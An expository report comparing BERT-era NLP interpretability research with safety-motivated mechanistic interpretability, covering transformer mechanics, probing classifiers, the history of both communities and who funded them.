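# BERT-era NLP interpretability and safety-motivated mechanistic interpretability compared

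## Two groups of researchers who look inside language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Its developers choose the network's layout and training procedure. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody decides what any single number is for. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned and how it gets from input to output.

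Two groups of researchers have studied the insides of language models, and for some years they had little contact. The older group began in academic natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and was most active in the years after Google researchers introduced the model BERT in 2018. The younger group came out of research on image models and attracted people worried about the risks of advanced AI. It began studying language models at the end of 2021. Both groups studied the same kind of network, the transformer.

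### What a transformer does with a sentence

Given the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty," a transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here each word can count as one token. It then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Every token now has a running vector, and each layer of the network computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream. Most BERT papers call it an embedding or a representation. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its value at one layer for one token is an example of an activation, which is any vector the model computes as it processes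 text.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Write $x_j$ for the running vector of token $j$. For token $i$, a head computes

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_V \, x_j$$

and adds $h_i$ to the running vector of token $i$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over $j$. The head obtains them by comparing a "query" vector from token $i$ with a "key" vector from every token $j$: the better the match, the larger the weight. So the weights settle where the information comes from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what the head copies. At the position of "cabinet", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "keys" and so add to the vector there something that marks the subject as plural.

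The second part is a feed-forward layer, or MLP layer, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original width. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the running vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

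BERT and the GPT models share this machinery but differ in which tokens they can use and what they are trained to predict. In BERT, every token can draw on the whole sentence. BERT is trained to fill in randomly chosen tokens that have been blanked out of its training text, so given "The keys to the cabinet [blank] rusty", it should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". It was also trained to predict whether two passages were adjacent in the source text. A GPT-style model predicts the next token using only the tokens before it, so after "The keys to the cabinet" it must assign a higher probability to "are" without access to "rusty", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is also much larger, with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, compared with 12 layers and 110 million parameters in the base version of BERT.

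### The NLP interpretability community

Before neural networks, NLP systems relied on properties that people had chosen by hand, such as a word's part of speech or its place in a parse tree. Neural networks outperformed these systems without using them. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), much of the early analysis work was done by researchers testing whether the networks had learned to represent these linguistic concepts on their own. Jeffrey Elman was already exploring this question in 1991, when he plotted how the internal state of a small recurrent network changed as it processed a sentence word by word.

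Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the modern wave of NLP interpretability to 2016, when NLP researchers began to publish focused studies of linguistic structure in recurrent networks. These were chiefly LSTMs, which take in one word at a time and update a single internal state. The first BlackboxNLP workshop was held in November 2018 at EMNLP, a large NLP conference. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, and describe participants who drew on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning. Some participants altered the input and observed how performance changed. Others tried to decode known properties from a network's internal states, built architectures that were easier to explain, or tested networks on artificial languages.

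The best paper at the community's first workshop dealt with the problem in the keys sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues decoded from a recurrent language model whether the subject was singular or plural, and traced when and where the network represented it. They then went well beyond cataloguing by nudging the internal states towards the right answer, which improved the model's predictions.

In 2020 the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society, added a main track for "Interpretability and Analysis". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience before then, so the track marks when NLP as a whole accepted the subject as part of the field.

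*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys over 150 studies of BERT, and the whole body of work is still called BERTology. The survey sorts the findings by the kind of knowledge involved (syntactic, semantic, world knowledge) and by where in the model researchers had located it.

The best-supported results concern grammar. Studies with different tasks and methods found that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. One team reconstructed the depth of parse trees most successfully from layers 6 to 9 of the 12. Information about word order is strongest in the lower layers, and the last layers are the most specialised for the training task. Researchers could recover syntactic structure from BERT's activations but could not extract full parse trees from its attention weights. BERT also passes the agreement test, as it assigns a higher probability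 to the correct verb form even when a distracting clause separates the subject from the verb.

Other results were hard to reconcile with these. BERT's predictions stayed the same when Ettinger shuffled the word order and removed subjects and objects. Swapping the names in a task about who a pronoun refers to changed 85% of the model's answers. BERT could fill in that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people. Rogers and colleagues suggested two explanations for the grammar results, that BERT's syntactic knowledge has gaps or that BERT does not need that knowledge for its tasks. They thought the second was more likely, because extra training on parsing made little difference to performance on other tasks. BERT also had a lot of redundancy, and one group cut most layers down to a single attention head without much loss.

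In their survey, Rogers and colleagues acknowledged that a classifier that decodes a property from an activation shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Different decoding methods also sometimes gave contradictory answers. They therefore pointed to work on what information BERT relies on to make a prediction, including experiments that remove a piece of information and measure how much worse the model performs. NLP researchers were already moving from describing what models represent towards testing what causes their predictions in 2020, before any safety-motivated group had published on the internals of transformers.

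### The safety-motivated group

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, all at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* in the online journal Distill on 10 March 2020. It was the first essay in a series known as the Circuits thread, and its subject was InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first is that features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, are the basic units of a neural network. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, small subgraphs from which a person can read off an algorithm. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

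For example, a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no clean car neuron, and the car signal is spread over neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. It would also explain polysemantic neurons, such as one in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They wrote that versions of their claims about features and about similarity across networks had been around before.

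Several members of the team then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and began studying language models. On 22 December 2021, Elhage and colleagues opened the Transformer Circuits thread there with a study of very small transformers, which had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Their stated motive was safety. They wrote that large models show harmful behaviour their makers did not foresee, and that reverse-engineering the models' computation, much as a programmer recovers source code from a compiled program, might explain present safety problems and even anticipate those of powerful models not yet built.

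Elhage and colleagues also wrote that nobody had attempted a comparable project for transformers or language models, although a survey had covered more than 150 studies of BERT almost two years earlier. Whether they were right depends on what counts as comparable. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches. A researcher can start from a concept, such as "plural", and look for the part of the network that carries it, or start from a part of the network, such as an attention head, and work out what it does. BERTology mostly took the first approach, while the Anthropic team took the second and also aimed to work out each part's function from the weights. The division is rough, because NLP researchers had been sorting BERT's attention heads by function since 2019. Elhage and colleagues also claimed no novelty for their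 conceptual points and said that many of them already appeared in other papers.

The biggest difference between the two groups was the people in them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were often drawn in by arguments that language models pose an existential risk, and a training programme for aspiring safety researchers became a main way into the field. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know about this work. When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

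Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side. Saphra had work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, and Wiegreffe took part in the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. Their history reflects that perspective, but other accounts give the same outline. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, also describe two communities that formed separately and then clashed. However, they wrongly cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the view that both communities had AI safety as their goal. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the two share curiosity, social responsibility and the wish for better tools. They attribute concern about catastrophic risk only to the newer community, where they say many hold it.

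### Four senses of "mechanistic"

The newer group calls its work mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term, and he has said he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Saliency maps were the dominant method for image models at the time but were losing credibility. In *Zoom In*, the word "mechanistic" appears only near the end, in the notes on who did what. Olah had begun in 2018 to look for the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". The first explicit definition came in the December 2021 paper, which compared the work to reverse engineering.

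Contrasting "mechanistic" work with saliency maps made sense in research on image models. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and mostly studied internal representations already, so the word marked no clear boundary in their field. Its meaning drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found four senses in use. The two right-hand columns below show how each sense applies to a kind of study that NLP researchers had published by 2020.

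| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Decoding "plural" from BERT's activations | Changing an activation to test its effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Explaining behaviour through causal mechanisms inside the network | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Anything from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No |
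| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, above all on language models | Yes | Yes |

Under the narrow cultural definition, Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to one community or the other by how its lead authors entered the field, whatever its method. This produces odd results. In an influential 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the December 2021 paper, counted the technique of swapping activations between runs as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Some researchers, by contrast, want to tighten the narrow technical definition to require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work labeled mechanistic.

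Recent surveys use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in different ways. Sharkey and colleagues use it in a technical sense, to mean the study of the mechanisms by which networks generalise, and they include probes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that scattered communities have increasingly come together under the term, and they count Elman's 1991 work as part of its history.

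One question in this comparison is whether academic NLP would have reached features, superposition and circuits by itself, and if so, when. The answer depends heavily on the sense of "mechanistic". If the word covers any look at a model's internals, academic NLP was already doing mechanistic work by 2016, and the question is settled. If it means the output of one community, nobody else could have produced it, by definition. From here on, this report uses the word in its narrow technical sense when describing a method or a result. "Safety-motivated interpretability" refers to the newer group. This term is close to the narrow cultural sense of "mechanistic", but the test is the stated motive of authors or funders. The two broad senses appear only where a source uses them.

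## Whose absence is imagined, and what counts as arriving

Asking whether academic NLP would have reached features, superposition and circuits by itself means imagining a history without the safety-motivated group. That group includes charities, self-taught researchers and company teams, and a history without the charities looks very different from one without Anthropic. "Reached" is also vague, since someone can state an idea in a workshop paper years before anyone tries it on a large model.

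### Three ways to remove the group

The table sets out three versions of this history. Each one takes away more than the one above it.

| Version | What is missing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No safety grants | Grants whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk from advanced AI | All the researchers, some with less money |
| No safety entrants | Also the people outside the large AI companies who took up interpretability because of AI risk | Academics and all the company teams |
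| No safety teams | Also the interpretability teams of companies founded or staffed on safety grounds | Academics, and company researchers with other motives |

In all three versions, companies still train and release the same language models. Imagining a world without BERT or GPT-2 would raise a different question, because there would have been little to study.

The counterfactual that removes grants has to keep investment in companies unchanged. Some investors in AI companies also worry about AI risk, and without their money Anthropic might not exist.

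The no-entrants version is about people, and the main evidence here is Saphra and Wiegreffe's history. They describe a training programme, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), as a main way into the field. It dates from 2021 and has support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Other entrants came through Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, or worked alone. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that counts advanced AI among the major risks it works on, paid Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research. Some of these people might have found the subject anyway, but without the arguments about existential risk, a newcomer with no background in the field would more likely have done something else.

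The no-teams version removes Anthropic's interpretability researchers and the OpenAI team that wrote the Circuits thread. It also removes the safety-motivated interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, but keeps the people at Google who studied BERT for other reasons.

That still leaves many people. Academic NLP in the narrow sense means researchers who publish at ACL conferences and the BlackboxNLP workshop, such as Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, one of the workshop's founders. Academic machine learning is wider and includes people who came from image models or data visualisation, such as David Bau at Northeastern University and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. There are also company researchers without a safety motive. Wattenberg and Viégas were among them at Google, where they and five colleagues published a 2021 study of how interpretations of BERT's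 neurons can be misleading.

The distinction between academic machine learning and academic NLP affects who gets credit. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, usually called the ROME paper after its editing method, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where GPT-style models recall a fact and then changed the fact by editing the weights. Belinkov was one of the four authors, but two others were at MIT's computer science laboratory, and the formula for the edit came from Bau's earlier work on image generators. The paper is therefore fully a product of academic machine learning, but only partly one of academic NLP in the narrow sense.

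Some of the people who remain have kept working without safety funding. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci, Saphra and others studied fifty training runs of language models. They credit the Dutch Research Council, the European Research Council and a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, and name no safety funder. They also needed help from outside the universities. The company Stability AI gave them computing time, and van der Wal began the project as an intern at EleutherAI, which releases open language models.

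### Four stages of arrival

An idea can arrive in four stages, and each stage has its own date.

1. Stated. Someone publishes the idea precisely enough that another researcher could test it.
2. Shown on a real language model. Someone publishes an experiment on a model trained on ordinary text, of a kind and size that people used in practice at the time.
3. Taken up as a research programme. At least three groups with no authors in common publish work that builds on the idea within about two years.
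4. Applied near the frontier. Someone uses the idea on a model close in ability to the best of its day.

The very small transformers in Anthropic's December 2021 paper are not real language models by this definition, because nobody used them for anything except the study. An idea demonstrated only on toy networks like these counts only as stated, however elegant the demonstration.

"Three groups" and "two years" are judgement calls, but some threshold is necessary because a paper can exist for years without much effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe list NLP papers on sparse encodings from as early as 2018, but the flurry of work they describe on sparse autoencoders followed Anthropic's 2023 results. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that split an activation into a few active features. Academics were early by the date of the first paper, but perhaps not by the date of the research programme.

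Reaching the frontier depends on access as much as on ideas, because nobody can study the inside of a model without its weights. In 2018 and 2019, BERT was among the best models of its kind and Google had released the weights, so anyone who studied it was working near the frontier almost by default. By late 2021, the examples of public models that Open Philanthropy gave to grant applicants were GPT-2 and GPT-J. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation described access to the internal computations of cutting-edge language models as "currently unavailable in academia". Without the safety teams, academics would therefore find the frontier stage much harder to reach.

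### Why the independent period ends in December 2021

Ideas and money from the safety-motivated group reached academic researchers on language models within a few months of each other. The first step was a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy. On 29 October 2021, Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted its section on model internals, *Interpretability*, which Chris Olah had written. Olah asked for research that would reverse-engineer trained networks, and wondered whether someone could "unfold" a network with polysemantic neurons into one without them. He was particularly interested in questions such as how large language models store facts and whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users.

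Olah also wanted methods that assume nothing in advance about what a network computes. That condition ruled out the many BERTology studies that started from a chosen concept.

Anyone, including academics, could apply to Open Philanthropy by 10 January 2022 for up to $1 million over two years. Applicants had to explain how their project would help avoid particular failures of AI alignment (building AI systems that do what their designers intend) or otherwise reduce the chance that AI systems take control of the future from humanity. This gave academics who studied model internals a financial reason to read the safety literature and describe their work in its terms.

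Elhage and colleagues published their study of small transformers on 22 December 2021. Meng and colleagues cited it in the first version of the ROME paper on 10 February 2022, and Geva and colleagues cited it in March in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). Open Philanthropy's grants followed in April. Nobody can therefore assume that an academic paper on language-model internals published after December 2021 is free of the newcomers' influence.

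The two citations are weak evidence that the influence was strong. Meng and colleagues mention the Anthropic study once, as consistent with their picture of how attention copies information. For the more important claim, that feed-forward layers store knowledge, they cite a 2021 paper by Geva and other academics. Much of the research behind the ROME paper was probably under way before the Anthropic study came out. So the cutoff is strict on the academics, and excludes some work that drew very little on the safety-motivated group.

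The Circuits thread was free to read from March 2020, so an NLP paper from 2020 or 2021 counts as a precedent for work on superposition and polysemantic neurons only if its authors did not draw on it.

### What the acknowledgements show

The ROME paper acknowledges a safety funder only in its later version. In the February 2022 version, Meng and colleagues acknowledge DARPA, the US military's research agency, along with the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli and Viterbi fellowships. The later version, retitled *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, still lists DARPA, the Israel Science Foundation and Azrieli, and adds that "an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy" supported Meng, Bau and Belinkov.

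ROME's main experiments and editing method were already in the February version, two months before the Open Philanthropy grant, so the grant cannot have paid for the original result. It may have paid for revisions and further tests. Someone who checked only the later version would mistakenly attribute ROME to safety funding.

Geva's papers from the same period show even less sign of safety funding. The March 2022 paper credits the European Research Council, a scholarship from the Séphora Berrebi Foundation and a fellowship for doctoral students in data science. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) thanks a colleague for feedback and names no funder. Acknowledgements are incomplete evidence, since authors may leave out a salary or a fellowship. Open Philanthropy also had a fellowship for individual AI researchers, and it paid $50,000 for an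 interpretability project at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, in collaboration with one of the fellows, Alex Tamkin. A little safety money could therefore have reached people in the field before April 2022 without appearing as a grant to a laboratory.

### Safety money and public money

The April 2022 round funded much more than interpretability. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $14,459,002 and lists Bau among the recipients for work on model internals. Several NLP professors received grants for other topics, including Yoav Artzi, Greg Durrett and Mohit Iyyer for techniques to enhance human feedback, and He He and Dan Klein for work on truthful AI. A version of the list from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, was updated in May 2025 and raises the total to $16,604,737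 and adds Belinkov under interpretability. Neither list gives individual amounts.

Artzi and Belinkov were among the academics who complained about the newcomers in 2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Taking safety funding evidently did not commit them to the newcomers' view of the field.

Bau's laboratory later received three more grants from Open Philanthropy. The first, in November 2022, was $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting large language models. The second, in September 2023, was $116,072 for a postdoctoral post for Sam Marks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* page. The third, in 2024, was $1,095,017 over two years. The three grants total about $1.77 million, not counting the undisclosed share of the April 2022 round.

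Open Philanthropy gave Wattenberg and Viégas, two professors at Harvard, $1 million over two years to study how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves. Good Ventures dates the award to January 2024. The Longtermism Fund also gave them $110,000, which the charity Giving What We Can expected to go mostly toward a computing cluster and hiring graduate students or postdoctoral researchers.

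Public funding was larger still, at least for Bau. In May 2024 he became lead investigator of the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that lets US researchers run very large open models and inspect their internal computations, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The NSF announced $9 million for it, about five times the three later Open Philanthropy grants to Northeastern combined. HigherGov, a database of government awards, shows that the NSF committed about $1.6 million at the start and that later additions raised that to $6.2 million.

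The government might not have covered everything the safety funders did. The NSF award came two years after the first Open Philanthropy grant, by which time safety money had helped Bau's group build a record in the field. Eleni Miltsakaki, the NSF's programme director for the project, also linked it to the White House executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But the NSF's director introduced the project by pointing to chatbots and how little people understand them, and that reason would have existed without any safety-motivated researchers. It seems most plausible that without the grants, the National Deep Inference Fabric or something like it would still exist, perhaps starting later, but Bau's laboratory would have had fewer people in 2022 and 2023.

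Money may have mattered less than enthusiasm, since a government grant can replace a charity's grant, but it's harder to see what would have replaced the supply of enthusiastic students. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with interpretability's popularity, and quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, as observing that researchers who have not yet started a PhD are most excited about "mechanistic interpretability". They also point to student societies at elite universities where people discuss existential risk and interpretability over meals.

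### Hard cases

Chris Olah is difficult to place in any of the three versions. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace his comparison of neural networks to computer programs back to 2015, and he worked on visualising image networks at Google before he joined OpenAI. He was already concerned with safety at Google, where he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Removing grants would have had little effect on him. Removing the safety teams would remove the groups he worked with at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he started before those groups existed and would probably have continued some of the work elsewhere. A workable rule is to keep everything he published before he joined OpenAI in all three versions, and to drop the Circuits thread and its successors from the no-teams version. This rule probably overstates how hard the academics' task would have been, especially for ideas that Olah first developed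 on image models.

Professors who took safety money for research they had already begun are easier to classify if each result is judged by its date. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit 2020 work by Vig and colleagues and by Atticus Geiger and colleagues with first applying activation patching to neural networks, a technique that swaps activations between runs. Open Philanthropy later gave $737,000 to a group led by Geiger for interpretability research, open course materials and a mentorship programme. The 2020 result still counts as academic, but the course materials and mentorship count as safety-funded. They matter for whether an idea becomes a research programme because they bring in people. Christopher Potts at Stanford also received a grant late, $743,500 in April 2025 according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record. That grant doesn't change how his earlier publications are classified.

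The date of a grant does not always show when a researcher arrived in safety-motivated interpretability. Wattenberg's Harvard group received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2024, but Giving What We Can describes him as a key contributor to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in 2022. He was therefore working with safety-motivated researchers well before the grant, and his arrival falls between the 2021 BERT study and the 2022 paper.

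Funders can be hard to classify too. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports science and technology, offers between $300,000 and $1 million per project in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* for work on detecting and mitigating deceptive behaviour in AI models, which was one of Olah's questions in 2021. Judged by its stated purpose, this is safety funding, even though a foundation with such broad interests would exist however the field's history had gone.

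## Probing classifiers and what they can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. From 2016, probes were the most common tool for linking the internal workings of language models to linguistic concepts, and nearly every later dispute about interpretability first arose, in some form, in arguments over probes.

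### How a probe works

To test whether BERT's activations encode parts of speech, a researcher starts with sentences in which people have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. She runs the sentences through BERT and saves each word's activation at one layer. BERT's weights stay frozen, because further training could change the activations to suit the test. She then trains a classifier to predict each word's tag from its activation and measures the classifier's accuracy on sentences it has not seen. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the tags are easiest to predict.

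The simplest classifier is linear. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $W$ has one row for each possible tag, $b$ holds one constant per tag, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of $W$ is a direction in activation space, and a tag's score depends on how far the activation extends along its direction. Many researchers instead used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which puts one or two layers of neurons between the activation and the answer and can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

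*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) studies image models. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels had a 99% error rate. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% after the last block of layers. Deeper layers cannot add information about the input, but they put the existing information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to a listing of the same file as code. The listing holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

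According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), NLP researchers were training linear classifiers on word vectors by 2015, and in 2016 two NLP groups began probing the intermediate layers of deep models independently of Alain and Bengio. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, August 2016) used 150,000 Wikipedia sentences to train classifiers on vectors that each represented a whole sentence. The classifiers had to predict the sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first.

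Some of the vectors came from LSTMs that had learned to compress a sentence and reconstruct it. Classifiers using these vectors reached 82% to 87% accuracy on sentence length, where always guessing the most common of the eight length ranges gives 20%, and up to 91% on word order, where chance is 50%. Classifiers using a much cruder vector, the average of a sentence's word vectors, did surprisingly well, with 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order, even though averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues attributed the length result mostly to the fact that averaging more vectors tends to produce a vector of smaller magnitude. For order, they suggested that some words tend to come before others.

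### The order of BERT's layers

The best-known probing result about BERT is that linguistic information appears across its layers in the same order as the steps of older NLP pipelines. Those pipelines tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then identified who did what to whom, and finally linked pronouns to the things they refer to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found this order by probing BERT for eight such tasks.

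They located each task in two ways. One probe had access to all 24 layers of the large version of BERT through a weighted average,

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{24} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

in which the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ sum to 1 and the probe learns them along with everything else. The average layer under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$, shows where the probe finds its most useful material. For the other measurement they trained a series of probes, giving each one access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score.

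Both methods put parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, but they gave different layers for these tasks. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the gap to shallow cues, which let a probe guess many examples correctly from early layers, while harder ones need later layers. This explanation weakens the pipeline interpretation, because a task's average position then depends partly on how many easy examples its dataset contains. Tenney and colleagues said that the early average for entity labels (person, place, organisation) reflected how many examples needed little context.

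Some individual sentences also departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled "toronto" a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. The entity type, which normally comes early in the pipeline, was therefore resolved after the semantic role, which normally comes later.

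*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examined how third factors affect the apparent order of processing in BERT, and Niu, Lu and Penn revisited the claim that this order matches the classical pipeline in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). The evidence is stronger for a rough tendency, with local grammar in the lower layers and meaning spread more widely, than for any exact sequence of stages.

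### A parse tree as a set of distances

Most probes attach labels to words or pairs of words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether the geometry of the activations encodes the shape of the whole parse tree.

A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the verb "are" is closer to "keys" in the tree than to "cabinet", although "cabinet" stands right next to it in the sentence. The structural probe looks for a matrix $B$ that turns differences between activations into these distances:

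$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts a single matrix $B$, shared by all sentences, to make the squared distances match the tree distances as closely as possible, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. To recover a tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning connected all its words by the set of links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of those links were also in the human parse.

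| What the probe received | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| No activations: each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Average of word vectors, nearby words weighted more | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

ELMo is an LSTM-based language model released shortly before BERT. The most important comparison is with the untrained layer, which mixes context into the word vectors at random and still reaches almost 60%. BERT-large scores about 23 points above that baseline. A companion probe, which predicted each word's depth as the number of links between it and the root of the tree, identified the root correctly in 90% of sentences at layer 16.

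BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions, but the probe's accuracy did not improve when the matrix $B$ mapped them to more than 64 or 128. Syntax, as the probe measures it, therefore fits in a small part of the space. This claim about how a language model arranges information appeared nine months before *Zoom In* proposed that features are directions. However, it concerns a subspace rather than single directions, and the researchers needed a corpus of human parses to find that subspace.

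Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep network trained as a probe would almost certainly parse better. They kept their own probe weak so that its success would show something definite about the activations.

### Decodable but unused

The main objection to this work, which Rogers and colleagues acknowledged in their survey of BERT studies, is that a model may carry information it never uses. The researcher adds the probe, and the model may contain nothing like it. For example, a probe can read sentence length from Adi and colleagues' averaged vectors because of how averages behave, but the averaging procedure never uses that information.

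Probes can also score well on untrained networks, which makes their accuracy even harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM layer with random weights and trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the output. The probe scored 96.3%, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer, even though the random layer had not learned to use parts of speech for anything. Saphra and Wiegreffe write in their history that, without careful design, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones.

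Researchers replied to this objection in several ways. Tenney and colleagues accepted it, writing that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", and recommended combining probes with tests of behaviour. Others changed the activations and observed the effect on the output, which was the only reply that directly tested whether the model used the information a probe had found. Giulianelli and colleagues had already run such a test in 2018 with their probe for singular and plural subjects. Amnesic probing later made the test more systematic by removing a property from the activations and measuring how much performance dropped.

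Another reply defends simple probes. Attention heads and feed-forward layers both begin by multiplying the running vector by matrices, so if a linear probe can extract a property, the next layer could too, with a single multiplication. A property that only a large network can extract might be out of reach for the rest of the model. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but it shows only that the information is available.

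Negative probing results are no more reliable as evidence than positive ones. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a representation, the representation does not encode that property, or does not encode it in a useful way. Tenney and colleagues warned that a pattern their probe missed could still be there. The classifier may be too weak to find it, or there may be too little training data.

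### Control tasks

If the case for probing rests on simple probes, researchers need a way to judge whether a probe is simple enough. A powerful classifier with plenty of labelled data can learn part-of-speech tagging by itself, using the activation only to identify the word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang replaced the real tags with random ones, fixed for each word. "Keys" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, for instance. The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

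They called the random version a control task and defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A selective probe does well on the real tags and badly on the random ones. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
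| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

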